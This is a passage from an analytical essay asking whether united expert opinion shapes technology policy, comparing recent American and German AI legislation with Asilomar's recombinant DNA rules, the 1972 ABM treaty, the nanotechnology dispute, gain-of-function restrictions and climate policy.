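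The issues in the national strategy matched those in the consultation closely, with a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.51 for parliament. But the participants were commenting on parts of the planned strategy, so they would have discussed its subjects whether or not they influenced it. The close match therefore doesn't show that scientists and businesses got what they wanted.

Lemke and colleagues warn that a fragmented debate could weaken a government's control of its agenda. But they cite research showing that Germany helped steer the European Union towards comprehensive, risk-based AI rules, so fragmentation evidently didn't prevent it from acting effectively in the EU. Their data also end three years before ChatGPT, when few German politicians had reason to argue about frontier models.

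The advocacy coalition framework simplifies American AI policy under President Biden into a contest between two coalitions. One wanted minimal regulation, the other wanted stricter controls, and the first largely prevailed. This describes the result well but is little help in understanding how experts divided, because it groups together everyone who wanted stricter controls. Ethics and safety advocates might have lost because they failed to cooperate, or because their opponents had more money and an easier task, since blocking a law in Congress takes far fewer votes than passing one. Coding positions on individual bills would help distinguish between these explanations.

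### How strongly each case supports the claim

The table shows how strong the evidence is in each case that the state of expert opinion affected the outcome. No case is rated strong, but ratings are higher if decision-makers cited the experts and if the obvious alternative explanations fit poorly.

| Case | Expert unity | Outcome | Support for a causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Low, with leading scientists on both sides | Passed, then vetoed | Weak to moderate: two members of Congress cited disagreement, but Newsom didn't, and lobbying was intense |
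| SB 53, 2025 | Fairly high on transparency | In force since January 2026 | Moderate: politicians credited the working group, but the law also demanded less |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | High among safety and ethics experts | Senate removed it, 99–1 | Weak: senators had other reasons |
| White House framework, 2026 | Mixed, and marginal to the reported bargaining | Not law by October 2026 | Very weak: interest groups led the fight |
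| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Low among safety advocates | Not law; Amodei later backed a minimum that states could exceed | Weak: criticism may have helped, but only the timing suggests it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Low | Not law by early December 2026 | Very weak: its sponsors were in the minority |
| German AI strategy, 2018 | High on subjects; positions unmeasured | Adopted | None: the study measured attention, not influence |

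## Earlier experts who united: recombinant DNA and missile defence

Most of the AI bills are too recent to show what united experts can achieve, but the history of older technologies offers more evidence. Stix and Maas, who warned AI experts against quarrelling in public, offer two groups of scientists as models. Biologists paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and then agreed on safety rules for them. In the 1960s, physicists and military strategists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would make the arms race worse, and in 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting such defences. Both groups influenced policy, but they were less united than their admirers suggest, and other causes explain part of their success.

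### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object, and after consulting colleagues Berg postponed the *E. coli* step. Fredrickson (1991) tells the story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, during the later controversy, so he is well informed but not neutral.

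Such experiments soon became much easier. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA. Any two pieces with these ends will join. When Boyer described the enzyme at a conference in June 1973, someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and voted to make their request public.

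The Academy put Berg in charge. In April 1974 he met for a day with six scientists he had chosen, and in July their committee asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA from other viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The committee also asked NIH to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. Biologists probably found the pause easier to accept because it covered only some experiments and would come up for review within months.

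### Asilomar, by invitation

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The organisers had invited scientists doing or considering such research, experts on its hazards, and people chosen by the session chairs. The organisers said they limited attendance so that the discussion could be frank. Journalists had to promise not to file stories until the conference ended. The praise that Stix and Maas mention for the scientists' commitment to open public discussion fits the years after Asilomar better than the meeting itself.

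Ethics and law made up one of the five subject areas, but they got only a lawyer's talk on the first day and a panel of lawyers on the third evening. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants at the start that discussing the hazards was more important than discussing the benefits. He also warned that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to. The text they approved is about keeping organisms inside the laboratory, and it leaves out biological weapons and changing people's genes.

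Even on this narrow question the specialists disagreed sharply. Most of the panel on animal viruses thought that existing precautions for cancer viruses would be enough for nearly all experiments. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, wrote a minority report that only he signed. It would have made researchers wait for safer carriers for the DNA. James Watson, who had helped call for the pause, now wanted it to end without the strict rules that another panel proposed. When a British bacteriologist asked which members of that panel had handled germs that cause epidemics, the members admitted that probably none of them had enough experience.

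Three things seem to have rescued the meeting. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This let researchers make an experiment safer without giving it up. The organisers also proposed a scale of precautions, so that people who disagreed about the size of a risk could still agree that bigger risks needed stronger barriers. Finally, the lawyers alarmed the scientists by describing negligence lawsuits and suggesting that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. According to Fredrickson, the scientists left determined to show that they could finish what they had begun.

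The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out the scale.

| Containment | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
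| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened host organisms |
| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested hosts |
| None adequate yet | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | Defer the experiment |

A biologist could copy trout DNA in *E. coli* in a low-containment laboratory with the safest host available, but copying mouse DNA required a moderate-containment laboratory and a bacterium shown to grow poorly outside it. If later research showed that mouse DNA was less dangerous than people feared, the experiment could move to a lower-risk category without anyone reopening the whole agreement. The statement described the classifications as provisional, with changes expected in both directions.

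The organisers wrote the first draft overnight, and on the last morning Berg had until noon to get it approved. Participants argued over the details and voted by show of hands. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique with Boyer, protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The organisers could fairly call this nearly unanimous, but participants were voting on an unfinished text under a deadline, so the vote is weaker evidence of shared belief than the count suggests.

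The scientists never discussed the section on how American institutions would check that researchers followed the rules. The organisers dropped it from the final statement and offered a possible model in an appendix instead. So the scientists had agreed on how dangerous various experiments were, but not on who would enforce the precautions.

### Federal rules and their relaxation

The day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. In June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4. Universities that ignored them risked losing their grants, so the agreement had some force even though Congress had passed no law.

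The rules stayed strict until the end of 1978. By then, scientists had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Some at Asilomar had already presented evidence for this, but there was little time to consider it. The biologists had said in 1975 that they would revise the rules as knowledge improved, which counts against the sceptical view that they loosened them because they were inconvenient. Laboratories have since used the technique routinely for decades. That record supports the relaxation, but it doesn't make the earlier caution foolish, since nobody had that record at the time.

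### The critics and the city of Cambridge

Some biologists had objected to the whole procedure. Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* on behalf of Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. They argued that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the technology wisely by themselves, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Jonathan Beckwith had led the first team to isolate a gene, so the organisers could hardly dismiss the signatories as ignorant. Participants received the letter on the third day but never formally discussed it.

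Science for the People later complained to NIH's committee that the committee had "brushed aside" many criticisms. In 1976 the group called for an immediate halt to all work that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally, including work by companies and the military (the full demand is in its *Current Opinion*). Berg had proposed a much narrower halt.

The public had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The city council held hearings in June and July 1976. In MIT's film of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. Scientists spoke on both sides. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, and later extended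 it by four months.

The council also asked for a board to review the research. Some people wanted it to include supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. In his August report for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager said he rejected this because he expected it to set members against one another. He appointed a board of citizens instead. They recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with extra local rules, including one that required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* (The Harvard Crimson) that Vellucci proposed a complete ban in February 1977, lost, and then voted with everyone else for the board's rules.

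Cambridge's experience suggests that the scientists at Asilomar agreed more because they had narrowed the question than because only practitioners had a vote. A board of laypeople in Cambridge considered an equally narrow question, whether the experiments were safe enough to do in the city, and reached much the same answer. The comparison is imperfect, because the board could start from federal guidelines that had grown out of Asilomar.

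Keeping the question narrow also left other concerns unaddressed. Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, warned television viewers that the technology could lead to the genetic engineering of people, which better laboratory ventilation would not prevent. Because the membership was restricted, people who had taken no part in the agreement felt no need to defend it. According to Distillations magazine, Berg told a senator during congressional debate in 1977 that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Harvard lobbied for federal control of the standards, largely because of its friction with the city of Cambridge. Some AI companies now want preemption for much the same reason.

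The Cambridge dispute was a failure of expert unity from Berg's position, but it was probably good for public oversight. It gave the city legally binding rules and residents a reason to trust research that nearly half the council had been willing to let proceed without a pause.

### Why some strategists came to fear defences

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler explains how a group of American experts came to believe, contrary to most people's first reaction, that such a system would make a country less safe. The study appeared in the journal issue that Haas introduced. Adler treats the group as a loose epistemic community, made up of several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals.

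Many of the physicists had first worked on defences. In the early 1950s more than twenty of them joined Project Charles, a study at MIT which concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start promptly. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who spent years on air and missile defence, changed his mind in 1957 while directing the staff of another government study. He became convinced that no defence would prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts.

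Strategists reached a similar view through different reasoning. At RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. A country that fears losing its weapons this way may be tempted to fire first, so the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies could both gain from measures that made their forces more secure. By this reasoning, each side is safer when the other's weapons can survive and retaliate, and a shield that stops the retaliation is dangerous. Most senior officers found this odd. Scientists whose real goal was disarmament were willing to support arms control as a temporary measure, so the coalition grew even though its members still disagreed.

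A missile defence could leave a country worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Soviet planners want to be sure 200 warheads could reach American cities. They need only 200 if there is no defence, but if they expect an American system to stop half, they will build 400. If the system then stops only a quarter, 300 warheads get through, and more Americans die than if their government had built nothing.

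The conclusion depends on the defence letting many warheads through and on the enemy responding. If a system reliably stopped 95% of warheads, Soviet planners would have to build 4,000, and they might give up instead. Physicists were well placed to judge whether anyone could build such a system, but they had less authority on how the Soviet government would react to one.

### Presidents and premiers

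The group had unusually good access to power. On 4 January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson invited all four people who had served as presidential science adviser since 1957 to a meeting, along with the heads of the armed forces. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records what each said. General Earle Wheeler, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted a missile defence system to protect 25 cities. He argued that it would limit damage and make the Soviets more cautious in a crisis because they couldn't be sure an attack would work.

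The science advisers all opposed this. Wiesner said that if both countries deployed defences, a war would kill more people, because each side tends to overbuild when it faces a defence. They were less united about a "thin" system, meant to stop accidental launches or a small Chinese attack. George Kistiakowsky opposed it, while Donald Hornig leaned towards supporting it if it would help negotiations with Moscow. Johnson summed up: "the Chiefs wish to go all the way; the scientists say No".

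Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, accepted the scientists' main argument and also gave the president cost estimates. The official estimate for the thin system was $4.2 billion, but it would probably cost 25% to 50% more. He expected the 25-city system to cost $40 billion over ten years, about three times the official estimate. He also warned that once the country started building, it would be almost impossible to stop.

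In September 1967 McNamara announced a thin system anyway. The experts may have helped to block the large system, but they did not prevent deployment. President Richard Nixon later redirected the programme towards protecting missile silos, and in 1969 scientists testified against it in Congress.

Some serious strategists supported missile defence, including Herman Kahn, who complained that about 90% of the scientists who spoke publicly or advised the government part-time on defence opposed ABMs. His figure was an advocate's estimate rather than a survey result, but it suggests how one-sided the public argument looked. Wohlstetter defended Nixon's version, which fitted his own theory because a shield around missile silos helps a country's weapons survive an attack. People who shared the strategists' theory of deterrence could therefore disagree about a particular system.

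Americans also took their argument to Soviet scientists, partly through the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs met privately. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at one of them in early 1964. From 1965 a smaller group, led on the American side by the chemist Paul Doty, met Soviet counterparts for ten years. The Americans kept in touch with their government. Before a trip to Moscow in December 1967, members met American officials, and almost all of these members thought the most useful thing they could do was bring the Soviets into official talks (archived *Notes from Washington Meeting*, 1967).

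The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was hard to persuade. In London in February 1967 he said he fully understood that defences could stimulate new offensive weapons, but he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy". He thought it perverse to prefer weapons that killed people to weapons that protected them. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains these remarks, which an American official copied from a British record. McNamara explained the argument to Kosygin four months later at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

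Five years later the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two ABM sites. Adler concludes that the agreement grew out of the American experts' ideas. In 1964 and 1965, while the scientists were meeting, Soviet articles had begun to discuss changes in military doctrine, which fits his account.

But Kosygin had another reason to sign, as he had said in London that ABMs were very costly. Adler himself lists several more reasons. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in technology, and they wanted recognition as equals, better relations with the West and money for the civilian economy. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Johnson too had told Kosygin at Glassboro that an agreement could prevent an increase in his budget. By 1972 the Nixon administration expected its ABM programme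 to remain limited whatever happened, and feared that it would lack political support for a race in defences.

Cost and rivalry explain fairly well why both governments wanted some agreement, but less well why it restricted missile defences so tightly, when Kosygin had recently thought it absurd to restrict them at all. The experts probably had their greatest influence on this point. But a Soviet government that feared American technology also had a selfish reason to limit ABMs in particular. Adler's evidence therefore supports the claim that the experts contributed to the treaty, but not that they brought it about alone.

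### The conditions for unity

Five working conditions might explain why these experts could agree and have an effect. They didn't all hold in both cases.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow question | Yes: how to do the experiments safely | Mostly: whether to build ABMs, though this required guesses about Soviet behaviour |
| A concrete measure | Yes: a level of containment for each experiment | Yes: don't deploy, and later a limit on sites |
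| Access to officials | Yes: NIH helped pay for the conference and used its rules the next day | Yes: advisers spoke directly to the president |
| Control over the dangerous activity | Yes: participants ran many of the laboratories | No: governments and armed forces decided |
| Limited commercial stakes | Yes in 1975, less so later | No: contracts worth billions of dollars |

Experts' control over the work seems to have affected how soon they got a result more than whether they got one. The biologists could agree to stop their own experiments, while the physicists could only advise, and waited years for a treaty after losing the argument over deployment. The biologists also had lower commercial stakes, at least at first. In 1975 they could still say that the technique had no practical application. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech the next year, and by 1980 Cambridge was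 reviving its review board to study manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). A conference held then would have included more people with a commercial interest in the technique.

Two successes can't show that any of these conditions is necessary, especially since people remember these cases because they succeeded. Cases in which experts stayed divided, such as nanotechnology and risky virus research, are a better test. Still, the comparison suggests that AI experts should be careful about taking Asilomar as their model. Most of them have no more power to halt a training run than Wiesner had to halt a missile programme, and the companies that can halt one stand to lose far more money than Berg did. AI experts are in a position closer to that of the physicists, who got their treaty only once both governments had their own reasons to want it.

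## Earlier experts who divided: nanotechnology and risky virus research

Stix and Maas offer nanotechnology as a warning. They say its experts quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Research that makes viruses more dangerous is a harder test of their argument, because experts have fought over it since 2011 and the American government has restricted it anyway.

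### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Nanotechnology deals with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. By comparison, a human hair is at least 80,000 nanometres wide. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything by placing molecules precisely. An assembler that could also copy itself might multiply out of control, a scenario people came to call "grey goo". Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, thought such machines were physically impossible.

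Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the four letters that Drexler and Smalley then exchanged in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler wrote that his machines had no such fingers. They would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, and the molecule's own bonds would keep its atoms together. He pointed out that living cells already do something similar with enzymes.

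Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that nothing working in water could make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that he meant miniature factories with conveyors and computers, without enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. He said that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

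By then the disagreement was much narrower than it looked. Neither man believed in the fingers, and they differed only on how many reactions a machine could control and how often those reactions would go wrong. Even small error rates matter. If a product takes 1,000 steps and each fails once in 1,000 tries, about 37% of the products come out right. With 10,000 steps, fewer than one in 20,000 do, unless the machine can detect and correct its mistakes. Nobody in 2003 could measure the error rate, because no such machine existed.

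Smalley's point about water has not held up well. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse it. The institute is not a neutral source, since Drexler co-founded it, but a later expert review also mentioned a protein complex in photosynthesis that doesn't operate in water. Smalley could be wrong about water and still be right that the factories wouldn't work.

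### Why the magazine printed two sides

Both men wanted the government to pay for nanotechnology but feared different threats to it. Smalley thought scary stories would reduce public support for the field. After reading 30 essays by Houston-area pupils, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought false reassurance would cause a worse backlash later. He also believed the United States was neglecting his kind of research because people wrongly considered it infeasible, and he compared this neglect to unilateral disarmament.

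Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the press helped to make this a fight between two camps. They coin the term "para-scientific media" for publications that have close ties to scientific journals but also seek readers elsewhere. In their account, people at these publications recruited Drexler and Smalley to help reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two polarized views. The two men also used the magazine, because each wanted to decide what counted as nanotechnology.

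The printed exchange fits this account. Baum introduces it by asking whether assemblers are physically possible, a yes-or-no question, although the letters end on a question of degree. Kaplan and Radin also say that the controversy influenced policy and research agendas. That is plausible, but this influence could have improved oversight, worsened it or left it much the same.

### What governments did about nanotechnology

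The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law on 3 December 2003, two days after the date of the magazine's issue. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies, so fear of grey goo had evidently not deterred funders. The act also required research on ethical and environmental concerns, public discussions, and a study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly. The study was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence.

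Drexler's supporters did lose one provision of the bill. According to The New Atlantis, an earlier version ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for his idea, was feasible. The final version limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as they do when water freezes. Chemists already knew that this worked. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study.

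The New Atlantis took Drexler's side, but this admission came from his opponents. The admission suggests that companies caused the change, perhaps helped by Smalley's earlier attacks, which made Drexler easier to dismiss. The printed letters can hardly have caused it, because the House was already debating the bill on 20 November.

The committee that carried out the study answered the missing question anyway. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found Drexler's arguments hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the eventual error rates, speed and range of reactions "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to something people could build. That advice was more useful to an official than either man's last letter. It came more than two years after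 the quarrel, a short delay given that the technology still didn't exist.

Regulators, meanwhile, were worried that some of the very small particles companies had begun to put into sunscreens and other products might harm the lungs. In June 2003 the British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, and their report made 21 recommendations (Hansard, 2005). In the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist in the study's working group, recalls that the physicists could deal with grey goo from first principles. The group spent its effort on possible medical and environmental hazards, using asbestos as an analogy for carbon nanotubes.

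The British experts got past the famous dispute within months, but the government was slow to act on their advice. Seaton says it set aside almost no new money for research on the hazards. Andrew Maynard, who wrote the foreword to the same collection, cites 45 sites around the world where people were releasing loose nanoparticles to clean up soil or groundwater, a practice the 2004 report had recommended prohibiting until more was known. Seaton thought the hazard was small compared with pandemics or air pollution, which is a reason to spend little on it whether or not experts are divided.

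American controls also came slowly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reviewed more than 160 notices of new nanoscale chemicals since 2005, according to its *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. It has limited some uses, required protective equipment and ordered tests. But it did not issue a rule requiring companies to report what they knew about materials already on sale until January 2017, after what Chemical Processing's *Report Your Nanoscale Materials* (2017) calls a ten-year effort. Companies had to report only once. The 2003 act authorised less than 1% of its funding for the EPA, although other agencies could also pay for safety research.

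The quarrel probably made it harder for Drexler's idea to get a fair hearing. There is little sign that it weakened oversight of the materials companies were selling, because Drexler and Smalley weren't arguing about those. It also did no lasting harm to funding. The president's budget for 2026 requested $1.45 billion, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget*. Stix and Maas say only that the field "arguably suffered" from its division, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

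### The ferret experiments

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people.

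Supporters said the work would show which mutations to look for in wild birds and help researchers prepare vaccines. Critics feared that the virus might escape, or that someone might use the published methods to make it. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind after seeing revised papers, though six of its members still voted against publishing Fouchier's in full. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012, as the biologists had done before Asilomar. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

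The pause didn't produce an agreement. In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, which included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called for researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had objectively assessed the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, formed within weeks. Its members said that scientists could do such research safely and that it was essential for understanding disease. Both groups included eminent scientists and collected hundreds of signatures, or close to it.

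The two sides' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than three million. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory did such work. Based on how many people a pandemic might kill, they calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier calculated that an infection from his own laboratory would spread to another person less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differed mainly because Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident records from other laboratories, while Fouchier accounted for the special precautions in his own.

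### Controls without agreement

These experts remained divided for a long time, and President Barack Obama's administration did not wait for them to agree. It stopped new funding in October 2014, three months after the rival groups appeared. Reason (2025) notes that the pause covered research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and that the three administrations before the current one each restricted gain-of-function research in some way.

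| Year | American measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Policy on "dual-use" research, which people could also use to do harm | Federal agencies review work on listed pathogens |
| 2014 | Matching policy for institutions | Universities must screen such work too |
| 2014 | Funding pause | No new money for experiments expected to make the three kinds of virus more dangerous |
| 2017 | Review framework | The pause ends, and the health department reviews the riskiest projects before funding them |
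| 2024 | Combined policy | One system replaces the earlier ones, starting in May 2025 |
| 2025 | Executive order | Agencies suspend funding for dangerous work while the White House writes new rules |
| 2026 | Current policy | A ban on funding dangerous work, with outside review of borderline projects |

Laboratory accidents and the COVID-19 pandemic also contributed to these measures. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, and the White House mentioned such accidents when it announced the pause. Later, the argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory made the technical dispute partisan. The critics had specified which experiments to stop, and these events gave politicians a reason to adopt their proposals.

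The rules have changed abruptly since 2025. President Donald Trump signed his order on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Universities had already prepared for that policy. The order gave the White House 120 days to replace it, and the replacement came out almost eleven months late, on 28 July 2026.

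The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, if the work could seriously harm society. These results include making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Work that only might have such a result goes to an independent review body, which advises the funding agency on whether the ban applies. The ferret experiments were designed to make a virus spread through the air, so they would presumably get no federal funding today. A study of how a drug binds to a flu protein might go to review if resistance was a possible side effect.

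On paper, this gives the government all three parts of oversight capacity. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work is dangerous, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is not dangerous. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. But a laboratory that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and the government says it needs new legislation to stop privately funded work. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, although officials will monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees, so nobody yet knows how well the system works.

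The policy has not ended the argument among experts. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy replaces a limited list of pathogens with a judgement about possible consequences. Reviewers must judge whether scientists in the relevant field would expect a bad result with "non-trivial likelihood", a question Lipsitch and Fouchier would answer very differently. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could hinder the response to outbreaks (Healthcare Purchasing News, *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*). A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asks what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

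A divided field can therefore still produce controls, even strict ones, but they haven't been stable. A united profession might have settled on one set of rules early and defended it against each new president, as biologists more or less did after Asilomar. The pandemic would have put any rules under pressure, though, so the experts aren't to blame for all of the instability.

### Climate science

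Unlike virologists, climate scientists agree with one another, and since 1990 a United Nations panel has summarised the evidence for governments every few years. Governments have responded with a treaty in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Most climate scientists had advised much faster cuts, yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Under the policies in force in 2025, the world was projected to warm by nearly 3°C by the end of the century, well above the Paris goals.

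Manufactured doubt explains some of this gap, but cost explains more. Almost everyone uses fossil fuels, while much of the benefit of giving them up goes to other countries and later generations. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or spare developing countries from similar commitments. The experts also agree more about the cause of the problem than the remedy, and people who accept the same science still argue about carbon taxes and nuclear power. Their advice has had some effect, because projected warming is lower than it was before the Paris Agreement, but agreement about the science wasn't enough to get governments to do what most of the scientists thought necessary.

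### Five cases in a grid

The grid sorts these three cases together with recombinant DNA and missile defence. A strong policy effect means governments adopted substantial limits on the activity that worried the experts, and the experts' arguments probably helped.

| | Strong policy effect | Weak policy effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts mostly united** | Recombinant DNA; missile defence, after a delay | Climate change, compared with what experts advised |
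| **Experts openly divided** | Risky virus research | Nanotechnology, especially molecular manufacturing |

Some of these placements are debatable. The missile-defence experts had serious opponents, and governments have done more about the climate than about most problems. Someone who judged nanotechnology by the EPA's limits on new chemicals might move it to the left. Still, many placements would have to change for unity and policy effect to correlate.

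Unity and success do line up in the three cases that Stix and Maas chose. Two fields cooperated and succeeded, and one quarrelled and apparently suffered. Climate change and virus research don't fit this pattern, which shows that experts can be united without getting their way, or divided without being ignored. But these exceptions don't show that unity is useless. If unity raised the chance of a strong policy from 30% to 60%, we would still expect many united fields to fail and many divided ones to succeed, and five cases are too few to distinguish that effect from no effect at all.

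### What chosen cases can't show

Asilomar is famous because it worked, while few people remember the meetings where scientists agreed and governments took no notice. A search for examples of expert unity will therefore find too many successes. Stix and Maas mention one failure, the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which followed a campaign by worried scientists. They treat it as background to the missile-defence story rather than as a case. Adding climate change and virus research doesn't remove the bias, since both are also famous, and they are useful here partly because they don't fit the pattern. A fairer test would list every technology that alarmed a substantial number of experts in some period, rate how united they were at the time, and only then look up what governments did.

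Even a fair sample could mislead, because an easy problem can lead both experts to agree and governments to act. The biologists at Asilomar could agree on laboratory coats and air locks partly because these precautions were easy to adopt and let the research continue, and governments could accept the rules for the same reason. A researcher who compared this case with a harder problem might attribute its success to the experts' unity, when it came from the ease of the precautions.

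The burden a limit imposes fits the grid better than unity does. Containing recombinant DNA was cheap, and limiting missile defences saved both superpowers money. Refusing to fund a few virus experiments upsets virologists but hardly any voters. Cutting emissions is expensive for nearly everyone. There was not yet any molecular manufacturing to limit. Patterns are easy to find in five cases after the fact, so this is a hypothesis for the fairer test. Stix and Maas conclude that history shows a significant benefit from collaboration, but they would first need to rule out this alternative explanation.

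They think some of these dynamics "may well transfer" to AI, though they acknowledge that the historical context differs. The comparison would be more convincing if they had asked what the remedies cost in each case and who had to pay. They also say that a mix of views is generally good for a science, and they want experts to cooperate only on selected policies. That position is easier to defend than a general rule that experts should unite.

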